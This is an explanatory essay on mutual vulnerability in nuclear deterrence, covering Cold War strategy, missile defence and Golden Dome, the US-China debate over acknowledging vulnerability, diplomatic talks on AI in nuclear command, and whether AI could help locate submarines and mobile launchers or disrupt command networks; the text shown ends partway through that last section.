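# Mutual vulnerability in nuclear deterrence, AI and US-China relations

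## What is mutual vulnerability, and why did it become the basis of nuclear deterrence?

Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each of two states can devastate the other even after absorbing a nuclear first strike. Striking first would therefore be suicidal, and the resulting standoff is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this position during the 1960s, though neither wanted it. Both sought an advantage but ended up facing an opponent they could not disarm. Many American strategists think the United States and China are now in the same position, as Santoro (2022) notes in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, although China's arsenal is much smaller.

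Mutual vulnerability has recently entered the debate about artificial intelligence in two ways. Some analysts fear that AI could end nuclear mutual vulnerability by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles or shoot them down. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival AI projects are vulnerable to each other's sabotage, and that this could be the basis for a deterrent resembling the nuclear one. Either claim could be true without the other, though both draw on reasoning from nuclear strategy.

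### First strikes and second strikes

Robert McNamara, US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, pointed out in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that "first strike" could mean merely shooting first. Strategists use it to mean an attack that eliminates the victim's means of retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, so even a large arsenal has very little of it if the weapons are all kept at three airfields.

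Counterforce means attacking the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. McNamara favored it early in his career as a strategist. In his "No Cities" speech (1962), he said that the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population." This goal may have been humane, but a force that can achieve it well can also be used to strike first. Damage limitation is the wider policy of destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm of a nuclear war, even if some get through. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara included both "Assured Destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack, and "Damage Limiting", by both offensive and defensive means. He soon came to emphasize assured destruction in public, but American war planners never gave up damage limitation.

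### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the classic account of why second strikes matter. If each of two states could disarm the other by striking first, even a government that wants no war would have a reason to attack if it suspected the other might. The other government can work this out, which gives it a reason to attack sooner, and the first can work that out too. Schelling compared the two to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet in the dark. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

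If neither side can destroy the other's means of retaliation, striking first gains nothing. A government that sees a suspicious radar return can wait to find out what it is, and each side's fear of attack no longer increases the other's. For Schelling, safety therefore depended on whether both arsenals could survive an attack, even if they were unequal in size. Equal arsenals could still be extremely dangerous if both were easy to hit.

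By the logic of mutual vulnerability, protecting weapons makes war less likely, but protecting people may make it more likely, because a government whose people are safe has less to fear from starting one. The ideal weapon would therefore be able to destroy a city but not a missile, and no enemy could find it. The submarine missiles of 1960 came close because they were inaccurate and well hidden.

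Strategists now call the result strategic stability. Americans usually divide it into crisis stability, when neither side has a strong reason to strike first, and arms-race stability, when neither has a strong reason to build more weapons.

### How forces survive

A country can protect its nuclear weapons from attack in several ways. A silo shields a missile with concrete and steel, so an attacker must land a warhead very close and use at least one, more often two, on each silo. But silos do not move, and they protect less well as missiles grow more accurate, especially once each missile carries several warheads and can threaten several silos. A submarine is fragile if found, and relies on the size of the ocean to stay hidden. A mobile launcher, which carries a missile on a truck or railway car, also relies on the attacker not knowing where it is at the moment of attack. It is easier to destroy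 than a silo and cheaper than a submarine. Bombers on alert survive by taking off when warned of an attack.

A state that combines these methods forces its opponent to solve several unrelated problems within the same half hour. In 1967, McNamara described an American force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, with about 40 percent of the bombers on high alert. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's figures, 400 of those would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The rest were kept in case a Soviet first strike destroyed much of the force.

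### Why a shield can make things worse

A hypothetical example helps explain how a missile defence could be dangerous, an idea that strikes most people as perverse. State B has 300 warheads. State A has a counterforce arsenal that can destroy 90 percent of them in a surprise attack, and a missile defence that can stop about 16 warheads before it runs out of interceptors.

| | Warheads B launches | A intercepts | Warheads that arrive | Share stopped |
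|---|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 300 | 16 | 284 | about 5% |
| B retaliates after A's first strike | 30 | 16 | 14 | about 53% |

The shield is nearly worthless against B's intact force, but it stops more than half of the weapons that survive a first strike. The defence is therefore useful mainly to a state that has already attacked, which gives B some reason to wonder whether the shield is meant to support a first strike.

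To get 30 warheads through again, B would need 46 to survive. At 90 percent losses, that requires an arsenal of 460, so B must add 160 warheads to offset 16 interceptions. B could instead hide its forces better. If A could destroy only 80 percent, 60 of the original 300 would survive and 44 would get through. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the defence stops a fixed number of warheads. A defence that stopped a fixed share of incoming warheads would favour neither case. But real defences have a limited number of interceptors, which an attacker can exhaust.

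Russian analysts made much the same calculation about their own country in the 1990s, when its missiles were ageing faster than Moscow could replace them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026), they feared an American strike on 80 to 90 percent of Russian silos, which would leave only 20 to 30 missiles for American defences to face. One of these analysts, Alexander Pikayev, estimated that 250 interceptors would very likely stop them.

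### From McNamara's shield to the end of the ABM Treaty

In June 1967, McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Moscow was then building its own anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and he saw nothing provocative in purely defensive weapons.

McNamara spent most of his San Francisco speech in September 1967 arguing that a heavy shield against the Soviet Union would be futile, because Moscow would simply add warheads until it had cancelled the advantage. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". He then announced that the United States would build a "thin" shield against China anyway. Gwertzman (1967) reported in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* that the thin shield would cost $5 billion, compared with $40 billion for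 the heavy version. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s, which could kill between five and ten million Americans without the shield and fewer than one million with it.

China was a real concern, but Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also been pressing for a missile defence system. *Time* recalled in *The ABM* that people joked at the time that it was a defence against American Republicans. Rostow (1967) observed in a memorandum to President Johnson that the "thin" version would also protect Minuteman silos against a Soviet attack. McNamara conceded that the case for the system rested on "marginal grounds".

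In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each side agreed not to build a missile defence of its national territory, but could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose its silo field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where it shut the system down in 1976.

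Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, read the ABM Treaty as a deliberate decision to acknowledge and preserve some mutual vulnerability. In effect it was, because a state that gives up a national missile defence leaves its cities exposed to the other's missiles. But the text never uses the word "vulnerability", and the preamble justifies the limits as a way to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. The treaty also did not restrict counterforce weapons, and both sides went on to deploy missiles with multiple warheads, which are very good at destroying silos. Either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The parties had therefore accepted vulnerability as a fact to be managed, not as a principle. Heather Williams, a contributor to Santoro's volume, calls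 the American practice of the period "ambiguous acknowledgement", which seems about right.

Ronald Reagan never liked mutual vulnerability, and in March 1983 he proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a shield, partly in orbit, that would make nuclear missiles useless. The Cold War ended before the technology was close to ready, and attention moved to smaller threats such as North Korea. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that within days crews broke ground in Alaska on a site the treaty had forbidden. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

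### Golden Dome

For two decades after that, American officials said that homeland missile defence was meant for small attackers and did not affect the balance with Russia and China. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 dropped that reassurance and called for defences against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The project has since been named Golden Dome. Beijing and Moscow objected that it would undermine strategic stability.

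The programme's actual aims are narrower, at least at first. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that it would prioritise defence against a "coercive decapitation" attack (a surprise strike on national leaders) and against attacks by rogue states. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme is scheduled to integrate existing systems by 2028 and then add new technologies, including directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

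Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ by a factor of six, but they are for different systems. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system broadly matching the executive order. Guetlein says the CBO costed a system he is not building, while the CBO says the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. Space-based interceptors account for 60 percent of the CBO's total. They must hit a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, and because satellites keep moving, most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. Engaging ten missiles launched almost together would therefore take 7,800 satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion* (2026).

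Funding for Golden Dome was somewhat uncertain as of November 2026. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but senators drafting the 2027 budget offered $9.4 billion instead of the $17.1 billion in one-time funds the Pentagon had sought, and asked for an independent cost estimate. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the programme's deputy director was unconcerned. The goal is still a first operational capability by summer 2028.

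None of this will end mutual vulnerability soon. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future, and the CBO also judges that its far larger hypothetical system could not fully counter one. But Lamb and Grego list "a ragged retaliation", the second row of the table above, among the smaller attacks that advocates of a limited shield want it to counter. A country with 300 warheads could therefore worry about a shield even if it could not stop all 300.

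### Two cities or twenty

The dispute about shields rests on an older one about whether it matters how badly a country loses a nuclear war. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 that any real political leader would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. If so, an opponent that can retaliate with a tenth of its arsenal deters about as well as one that can retaliate with all of it, and superiority gives no advantage. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this argument into a general theory in the 1980s. In the worked example, A's shield and highly effective first strike together reduce 300 warheads to 14, but A still loses up to 14 cities.

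The other school considers this argument hasty. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a war killing two million people and a war killing a hundred million are both tragedies but different ones, and that a government that could keep the toll to the lower figure and chose not to would bear heavy responsibility. In 1967, according to *Time*, advocates of a thick missile shield expected it to cut American deaths in a Soviet surprise attack from at least 120 million to 30 million.

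Another argument concerns credibility. The United States promises to risk nuclear war on behalf of its allies, but an enemy may doubt that it would risk losing Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. The promise is easier to believe if Americans have less to lose. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, defends American nuclear superiority largely on this ground. Swope and Dalton apply similar thinking to the new missile shield in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China and Russia?* They argue that the United States should seek an advantage because neither China nor Russia is seeking balance.

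McNamara argued that the lower casualty figures would not last, because Moscow would build more warheads and the toll would go straight back to 120 million. The record mostly supports him. Vladimir Putin justified Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and nuclear torpedo as ways round American defences. But Swope and Dalton can fairly reply that Russia and China expanded their forces while those defences were still small, and that nobody gives up stealth aircraft because an enemy will try to detect them. The stealth analogy overlooks Schelling's point, though. A better stealth aircraft does not by itself give a frightened opponent a reason to launch its nuclear missiles early, but counterforce weapons combined with missile defences might, because the forces that limit damage in a war would also make a first strike attractive.

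It is less clear whether nuclear superiority helps a state get its way short of war. Kroenig examined nuclear crises and found in 2013 that the side with more weapons tended to prevail. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear weapons, even in superior numbers, did little to help them succeed. The cases are few, who "won" is often debatable, and none of the nuclear crises ended in a nuclear exchange, so neither dataset offers much guidance to a leader choosing between losing two cities and losing twenty.

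## Should Washington acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China, and what have talks achieved?

American arguments about mutual vulnerability with China tend to mix up three questions. The factual question is whether China could devastate the United States after absorbing an American first strike. If it could, the policy question is whether the American government should accept this and plan around it or spend money trying to escape it. The diplomatic question is whether a president should acknowledge the vulnerability publicly, whatever the policy. Many people in Washington believe that the vulnerability is real, that policy should aim to reduce it, and that no president should ever acknowledge it publicly.

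### The Chinese force

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of which could not reach the American mainland, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), puts the total at about 600 by July 2026, with more in production. Zhang puts the current total at 620 and notes that the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile is about 3,700. Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos in three desert fields, along with new road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles.

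It is harder to say how many of these weapons would survive an American attack. Liang (2026) reports that, according to US intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of its 320 new silos, or about 107. An attacker who did not know which ones would have to hit all 320. At two warheads per silo, that takes 640, or about 40 percent of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under New START, its last arms control treaty with Russia, which expired in February 2026. If the attack destroyed 90 percent of the silos, about 11 Chinese missiles would be left. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to fire four at each of 11 incoming warheads. So if each missile carried a single warhead, the silos might contribute almost nothing to Chinese retaliation. China has a fairly good reason to fill all 320, because 32 missiles would then survive the same attack and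 21 of them would meet no interceptor.

This calculation favours the attacker because it leaves out China's mobile launchers and submarines and assumes its other missiles would still be in their silos when the attack arrived. But the Pentagon says China has begun building the ability to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. The submarines may not add much yet. In July 2026 China tested what was probably a JL-2, an older submarine missile, over more than 7,200 kilometres. That range covers Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks China had already replaced its deployed JL-2s with longer-range JL-3s by then, but Zhang still considers the sea-based force one of the arsenal's real limits.

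Even so, no president could rely on such a strike. In *To Reassure U.S. Allies in Asia, Admit Mutual Vulnerability With China* (2018), Hugh White, a former Australian defence official, argued that on the most optimistic assessment the United States would have a decent chance of disarming China, which is not good enough when it might still lose one or two cities. China then had less than half as many warheads as it has now. The United States is therefore vulnerable in fact, though perhaps by a narrower margin than Chinese planners would like.

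### What Washington accepts

When White wrote, no American strategy document had acknowledged mutual vulnerability with China, and the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did not either. Successive administrations have instead kept pursuing damage limitation, and Golden Dome is the most ambitious effort so far.

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Tong Zhao (2026), a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the two governments see this policy very differently. Chinese analysts usually judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons to deal with non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war, and they think American strategy does both. Washington regards damage limitation as a rational use of superior forces and denies that it is pursuing nuclear warfighting. American strategists expect that a China losing a conventional war would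 threaten to use nuclear weapons to make the United States back down. Zhao finds that each side thinks it is only responding to the other, and he sees little prospect of arms control agreements for now.

American officials have begun to describe China as a coming nuclear peer, which concedes most of the factual case that the two countries are mutually vulnerable. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's warning that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, says that Beijing is building "toward parity".

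### Why Beijing objects to missile defence

According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Chinese experts worry that American interceptors could stop the weakened retaliation China could launch after a first strike. Golden Dome has increased this worry. Air University (2025), a US Air Force institution, found that Chinese government and military sources were particularly concerned about "active launch suppression", which raises the threat of pre-emptive strikes on China's missiles. Beijing also expects an arms race in space.

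The objection is closely tied to no first use, China's promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that makes this promise needs a second-strike capability. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), many Chinese authors used to think a lean arsenal was enough for this. They also say that mutual vulnerability, however unequal, makes the promise possible. Recent Chinese writings count conventional precision missiles among the weapons that could undermine a nuclear deterrent. These missiles make the problem harder because Washington could use them to attack Chinese nuclear forces without using a nuclear weapon.

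In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation suspects that some of China's complaints about American missile defences are for show, since China is building its own. He has a point, but the two countries' defences are not equally threatening, because China's would face a far larger retaliation than America's would.

### The case for saying so

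Zhao argued in *Why Is China Building Up Its Nuclear Arsenal?*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), that the buildup is ultimately an attempt to make Washington accept mutual vulnerability. If he is right, Washington could remove a reason for the buildup by accepting mutual vulnerability. APLN (2025) describes a loop in which new American weapons confirm Beijing's belief that Washington will never accept a Chinese second-strike capability, so China builds more weapons and Americans call for more in turn. Acknowledging mutual vulnerability could break this loop "in theory".

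George Perkovich, also of the Carnegie Endowment, wants the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability "as a fact and necessary policy". Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, reasons that both countries will have the money to keep each other vulnerable for the foreseeable future, so the United States would not give up any real chance of escaping it. Acknowledgement would also offer China something, whereas Washington has invited it to nuclear talks for decades without showing any interest in parity or in serious limits on missile defence. The official who led the first Trump administration's effort told Beijing that a country wishing to be a great power must reverse its nuclear buildup, a demand Chinese audiences found bitterly funny. Perkovich adds that if Washington made a reasonable offer and China refused even to explore it, the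 United States would at least have learned something about Chinese intentions.

Perkovich's fuller idea of strategic stability requires much more than acknowledging mutual vulnerability. The United States would not try to subvert the Chinese government or encourage Taiwanese independence, and China would not use force to change the status quo in Taiwan or anywhere else. He concedes that this looks politically impossible. Acknowledgement is the easiest part of this bargain, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is worth anything without the rest.

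White makes a different argument, that Washington cannot explain to its allies why it would accept the risk of defending Japan against China if it will not admit that risk. During the Cold War, the United States openly admitted the losses it would suffer in a war and promised to fight anyway, and its allies mostly believed the promise. White also asks what a president would do over Taiwan if half a million Americans might die. American losses would be no smaller if ten times as many Chinese died, and China probably cares more about the outcome because it is closer.

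### Doubts, conditions and allies

In the Pacific Forum volume that Santoro introduced (Williams, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), Matthew Costlow questions the assumptions behind a declaration of mutual vulnerability, and Lewis Dunn asks how Washington could make one "and get something". Brad Roberts, who ran nuclear and missile defence policy in Barack Obama's Pentagon, rethinks the idea for an era of strategic competition. Elsewhere, in a passage that Perkovich quotes, he has complained that American experts explain how Chinese restraint would benefit the United States much better than they explain what China would gain from it.

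The basic worry is that Beijing would accept the concession and give nothing in return. A president can make the declaration only once, and retracting it would look like a threat. This favours Dunn's approach of asking for something in exchange, which could be a regular nuclear dialogue or advance notice of missile tests. But a declaration made as part of a trade would be a less convincing sign of goodwill, which is what Perkovich wanted it to be.

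Allies fear that if both Washington and Beijing think a nuclear war would be suicidal, Beijing may conclude that a smaller war is safe. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and it worries Japan because a smaller war could well include missile attacks on Japanese bases. Many in Tokyo would take an American acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability as a hint that the United States might stay out of such a war. South Korea has the added problem that North Korea could demand the same acknowledgement for its much smaller arsenal. Support among South Koreans for building their own nuclear weapons is already high, at 71 percent in a 2022 Chicago Council survey.

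White thinks Japan may well have urged Washington to keep quiet about mutual vulnerability, which he calls "whistling past the graveyard". He is right that silence hides nothing from Beijing. But allies already know how many missiles China has and are trying to guess what Washington intends, and a sudden announcement would be evidence about that. White's case may also be weakened by his book urging the United States to share power with China in Asia. The Cold War is a mixed precedent. NATO survived American vulnerability, but France built its own bomb partly because Charles de Gaulle did not believe that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris.

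Peters rejects mutual vulnerability altogether. He argues that with three nuclear peers, two could combine against the third and achieve a disarming first strike that neither could manage alone, so the United States needs missile defences to protect its ability to retaliate. This argument may hold for silos and bomber bases, where more attacking warheads destroy more targets. It is much weaker for submarines, which carry about half of America's deployed warheads, because having more Chinese warheads would not help an attacker find submarines at sea.

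His argument about small attacks is better. An enemy could fire a handful of missiles at an undefended United States and hope for a negotiated settlement. Against a decent shield, it would have to launch dozens or hundreds, which would almost certainly bring a devastating response, so it might not launch any. A shield could deter small attacks this way without ending mutual vulnerability, so a president could in principle defend against them while admitting that China can devastate the country. But interceptors that can stop a small first strike can also stop a small retaliatory one.

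Peters also points out that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union for the first fifteen years of the Cold War and chose not to. This is real evidence of American restraint, but it does less to show that the weaker side will trust that restraint during a crisis, which was Schelling's concern. Peters ends by allowing that stability among three powers may require "political actions" as well as weapons, which brings him closer to Perkovich's position.

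### Would words change what China builds?

The best evidence comes from China's own history. According to Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, Beijing has always based the size of its nuclear force on whichever country it considered its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped building weapons and producing fissile material, even though the force had little ability to strike the United States. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

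This history supports both sides of the argument. China once decided that it had enough warheads, so it will not necessarily keep adding them forever. But it stopped because of what its missiles could do, and there is no sign that it was waiting for a declaration from Moscow. Zhang expects the extent of the present buildup to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds. If an American president acknowledged vulnerability while the Pentagon tested space-based interceptors, a Chinese planner would presumably still plan around the interceptors. The planner might also remember that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice, and that a president's statement is easier to abandon than a treaty.

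Restraint in what Washington builds might work better. An adversary has answered unilateral American restraint in kind without a formal agreement at least once, although Peters says there is no historical example. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from surface ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the Soviet Union, unlike China today, was collapsing at the time.

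Chinese aims may also have grown. In *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, Zhao (2022) warned that the competition would become harder to contain if China wanted the means to manage escalation during a war as well as a basic second-strike capability. Beijing's white paper of November 2025 promises to keep its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" but gives no number, so that level could rise. Acknowledgement by itself would probably change Chinese plans very little. It might achieve more as a first step toward limits on missile interceptors, which Washington is not currently offering.

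### Unofficial talks

For most of the past two decades, American and Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons more than their governments have. A Track 1.5 dialogue, in which serving officials join experts in a private capacity, ran from 2004 until 2019, when the first Trump administration withdrew its funding. In March 2024 a smaller Track II group, without serving officials, met in Shanghai. The Americans asked whether China might threaten nuclear use if it were losing a war over Taiwan. David Santoro, the American organiser, told Reuters that the Chinese participants were "absolutely convinced" that they could win such a war conventionally. This was meant to reassure the Americans, and it may have eased concern about nuclear use, though not about a conventional war. The group met again in 2025.

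Such meetings can at least reveal misunderstandings before they matter. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If experienced people can misread each other that badly in a simulation, even a carefully worded statement about vulnerability could easily be misread.

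The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua contributors, thinks it is unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, command posts and links leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use). He would rather break nuclear operations down into steps, identify where AI is dangerous and agree on red lines there. Xiao Qian worries that as AI systems become more opaque, one government may mistake a malfunction in the other's system for an attack.

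In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that both governments keep humans in control of any cyberattack on nuclear command systems, agree on red lines and set up a hotline. Carla Freeman, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, has doubts about hotlines, and some evidence supports her doubts. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

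### Official talks

Official nuclear talks have been rare and short-lived. Arms control officials met in Washington in November 2023, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended the consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. American officials usually want nuclear talks because the relationship is unstable, so the two sides disagree about which should come first.

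AI has proved easier to discuss. The two governments first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. Sun calls this a clear red line and would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. It covers only the decision to launch, not the AI that might sort the radar data or draw up the options for the person deciding. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear or AI matters. One likely reason is that such agreements don't require either government to give up a weapon.

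Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

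The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In a television interview afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is looser than the Lima wording, since a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

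Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day for the first three-way talks among the leaders. Beforehand, Zhang's *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) had urged them to start work on a trilateral arms control agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) describes a Chinese Foreign Ministry declaration that commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but includes no new arms control agreement. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might be a turning point in world history or a quickly forgotten photo op.

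None of these agreements commits the United States to accept that China can retaliate, and none limits the weapons that might prevent retaliation. A president could honour every promise about human control and still personally order a first strike on China's silos, then use interceptors against any surviving missiles that China launched.

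## Could AI end mutual vulnerability?

AI would end mutual vulnerability if it let one state strike first and escape devastating retaliation. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, distinguish three ways an attacker could escape retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the rival's command network, so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Or it could intercept whatever the rival launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all three, but probably not enough to make a first strike safe.

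### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater absorbs radar, so navies have to listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it while commercial shipping keeps adding noise.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that mean little separately, such as faint sonar returns, the slight magnetic disturbance around a steel hull and a surface wake that satellite radar may detect. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects more from these methods than Winter-Levy does. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes adding satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea, which in clear weather could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But Pimpale accepts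 that satellites would locate a submarine only temporarily, and that following it would take underwater drones. Today's drones have little endurance, and an attacker would need an enormous number of them, some in waters its rival controls.

The rival can also respond cheaply by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or keeping its submarines close to home behind sensors of its own. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. The Cold War record is slightly less reassuring, because the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and Moscow was slow to adapt. Still, the Navy never came close to being able to sink them all at once. China's missile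 submarines may be easier to find than American ones. It has only six, and one Chinese expert considers them worse than those of other nuclear powers, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

### Mobile launchers

AI seems likely to help more on land. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and recognising a known type of vehicle in many images is a standard machine-learning task. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives American developers good training images.

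An attacker that doesn't know a launcher's exact position can bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads, but it needs to know how far the launcher could have driven since the last sighting. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher last seen half an hour before the warheads land could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the gap is five minutes, the circle shrinks to under 80. Faster image processing could greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs, but software cannot shorten the half-hour flight of a missile from the United States. According to Pimpale, a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave a circle of about 310 square kilometres. A launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, although in practice it mostly has to stay on roads.

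Lalwani points out that a defender can also put netting over roads, build decoy vehicles, and move its launchers between tunnels and bridges. Darkness and cloud used to hide launchers too, but radar satellites can see through both. In a crisis the defender could attack the satellites, which would be very provocative.

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, together with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to a car insurer's phone app that can learn a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving instead. The comparison shows how much an analyst can infer from ordinary data, but a missile crew, unlike a customer who installed the app to get a discount, is trying to hide and can leave its phones behind.

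### Command networks

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. AI adds little against such a bunker because an attacker may already know its location but be unable to destroy it.

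An AI system could find flaws in the software that carries warnings and orders. But to exploit them, an attacker would probably have to keep access to the network for a long time, and a government that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, only on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves are not networked. A cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, though a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt launchers.

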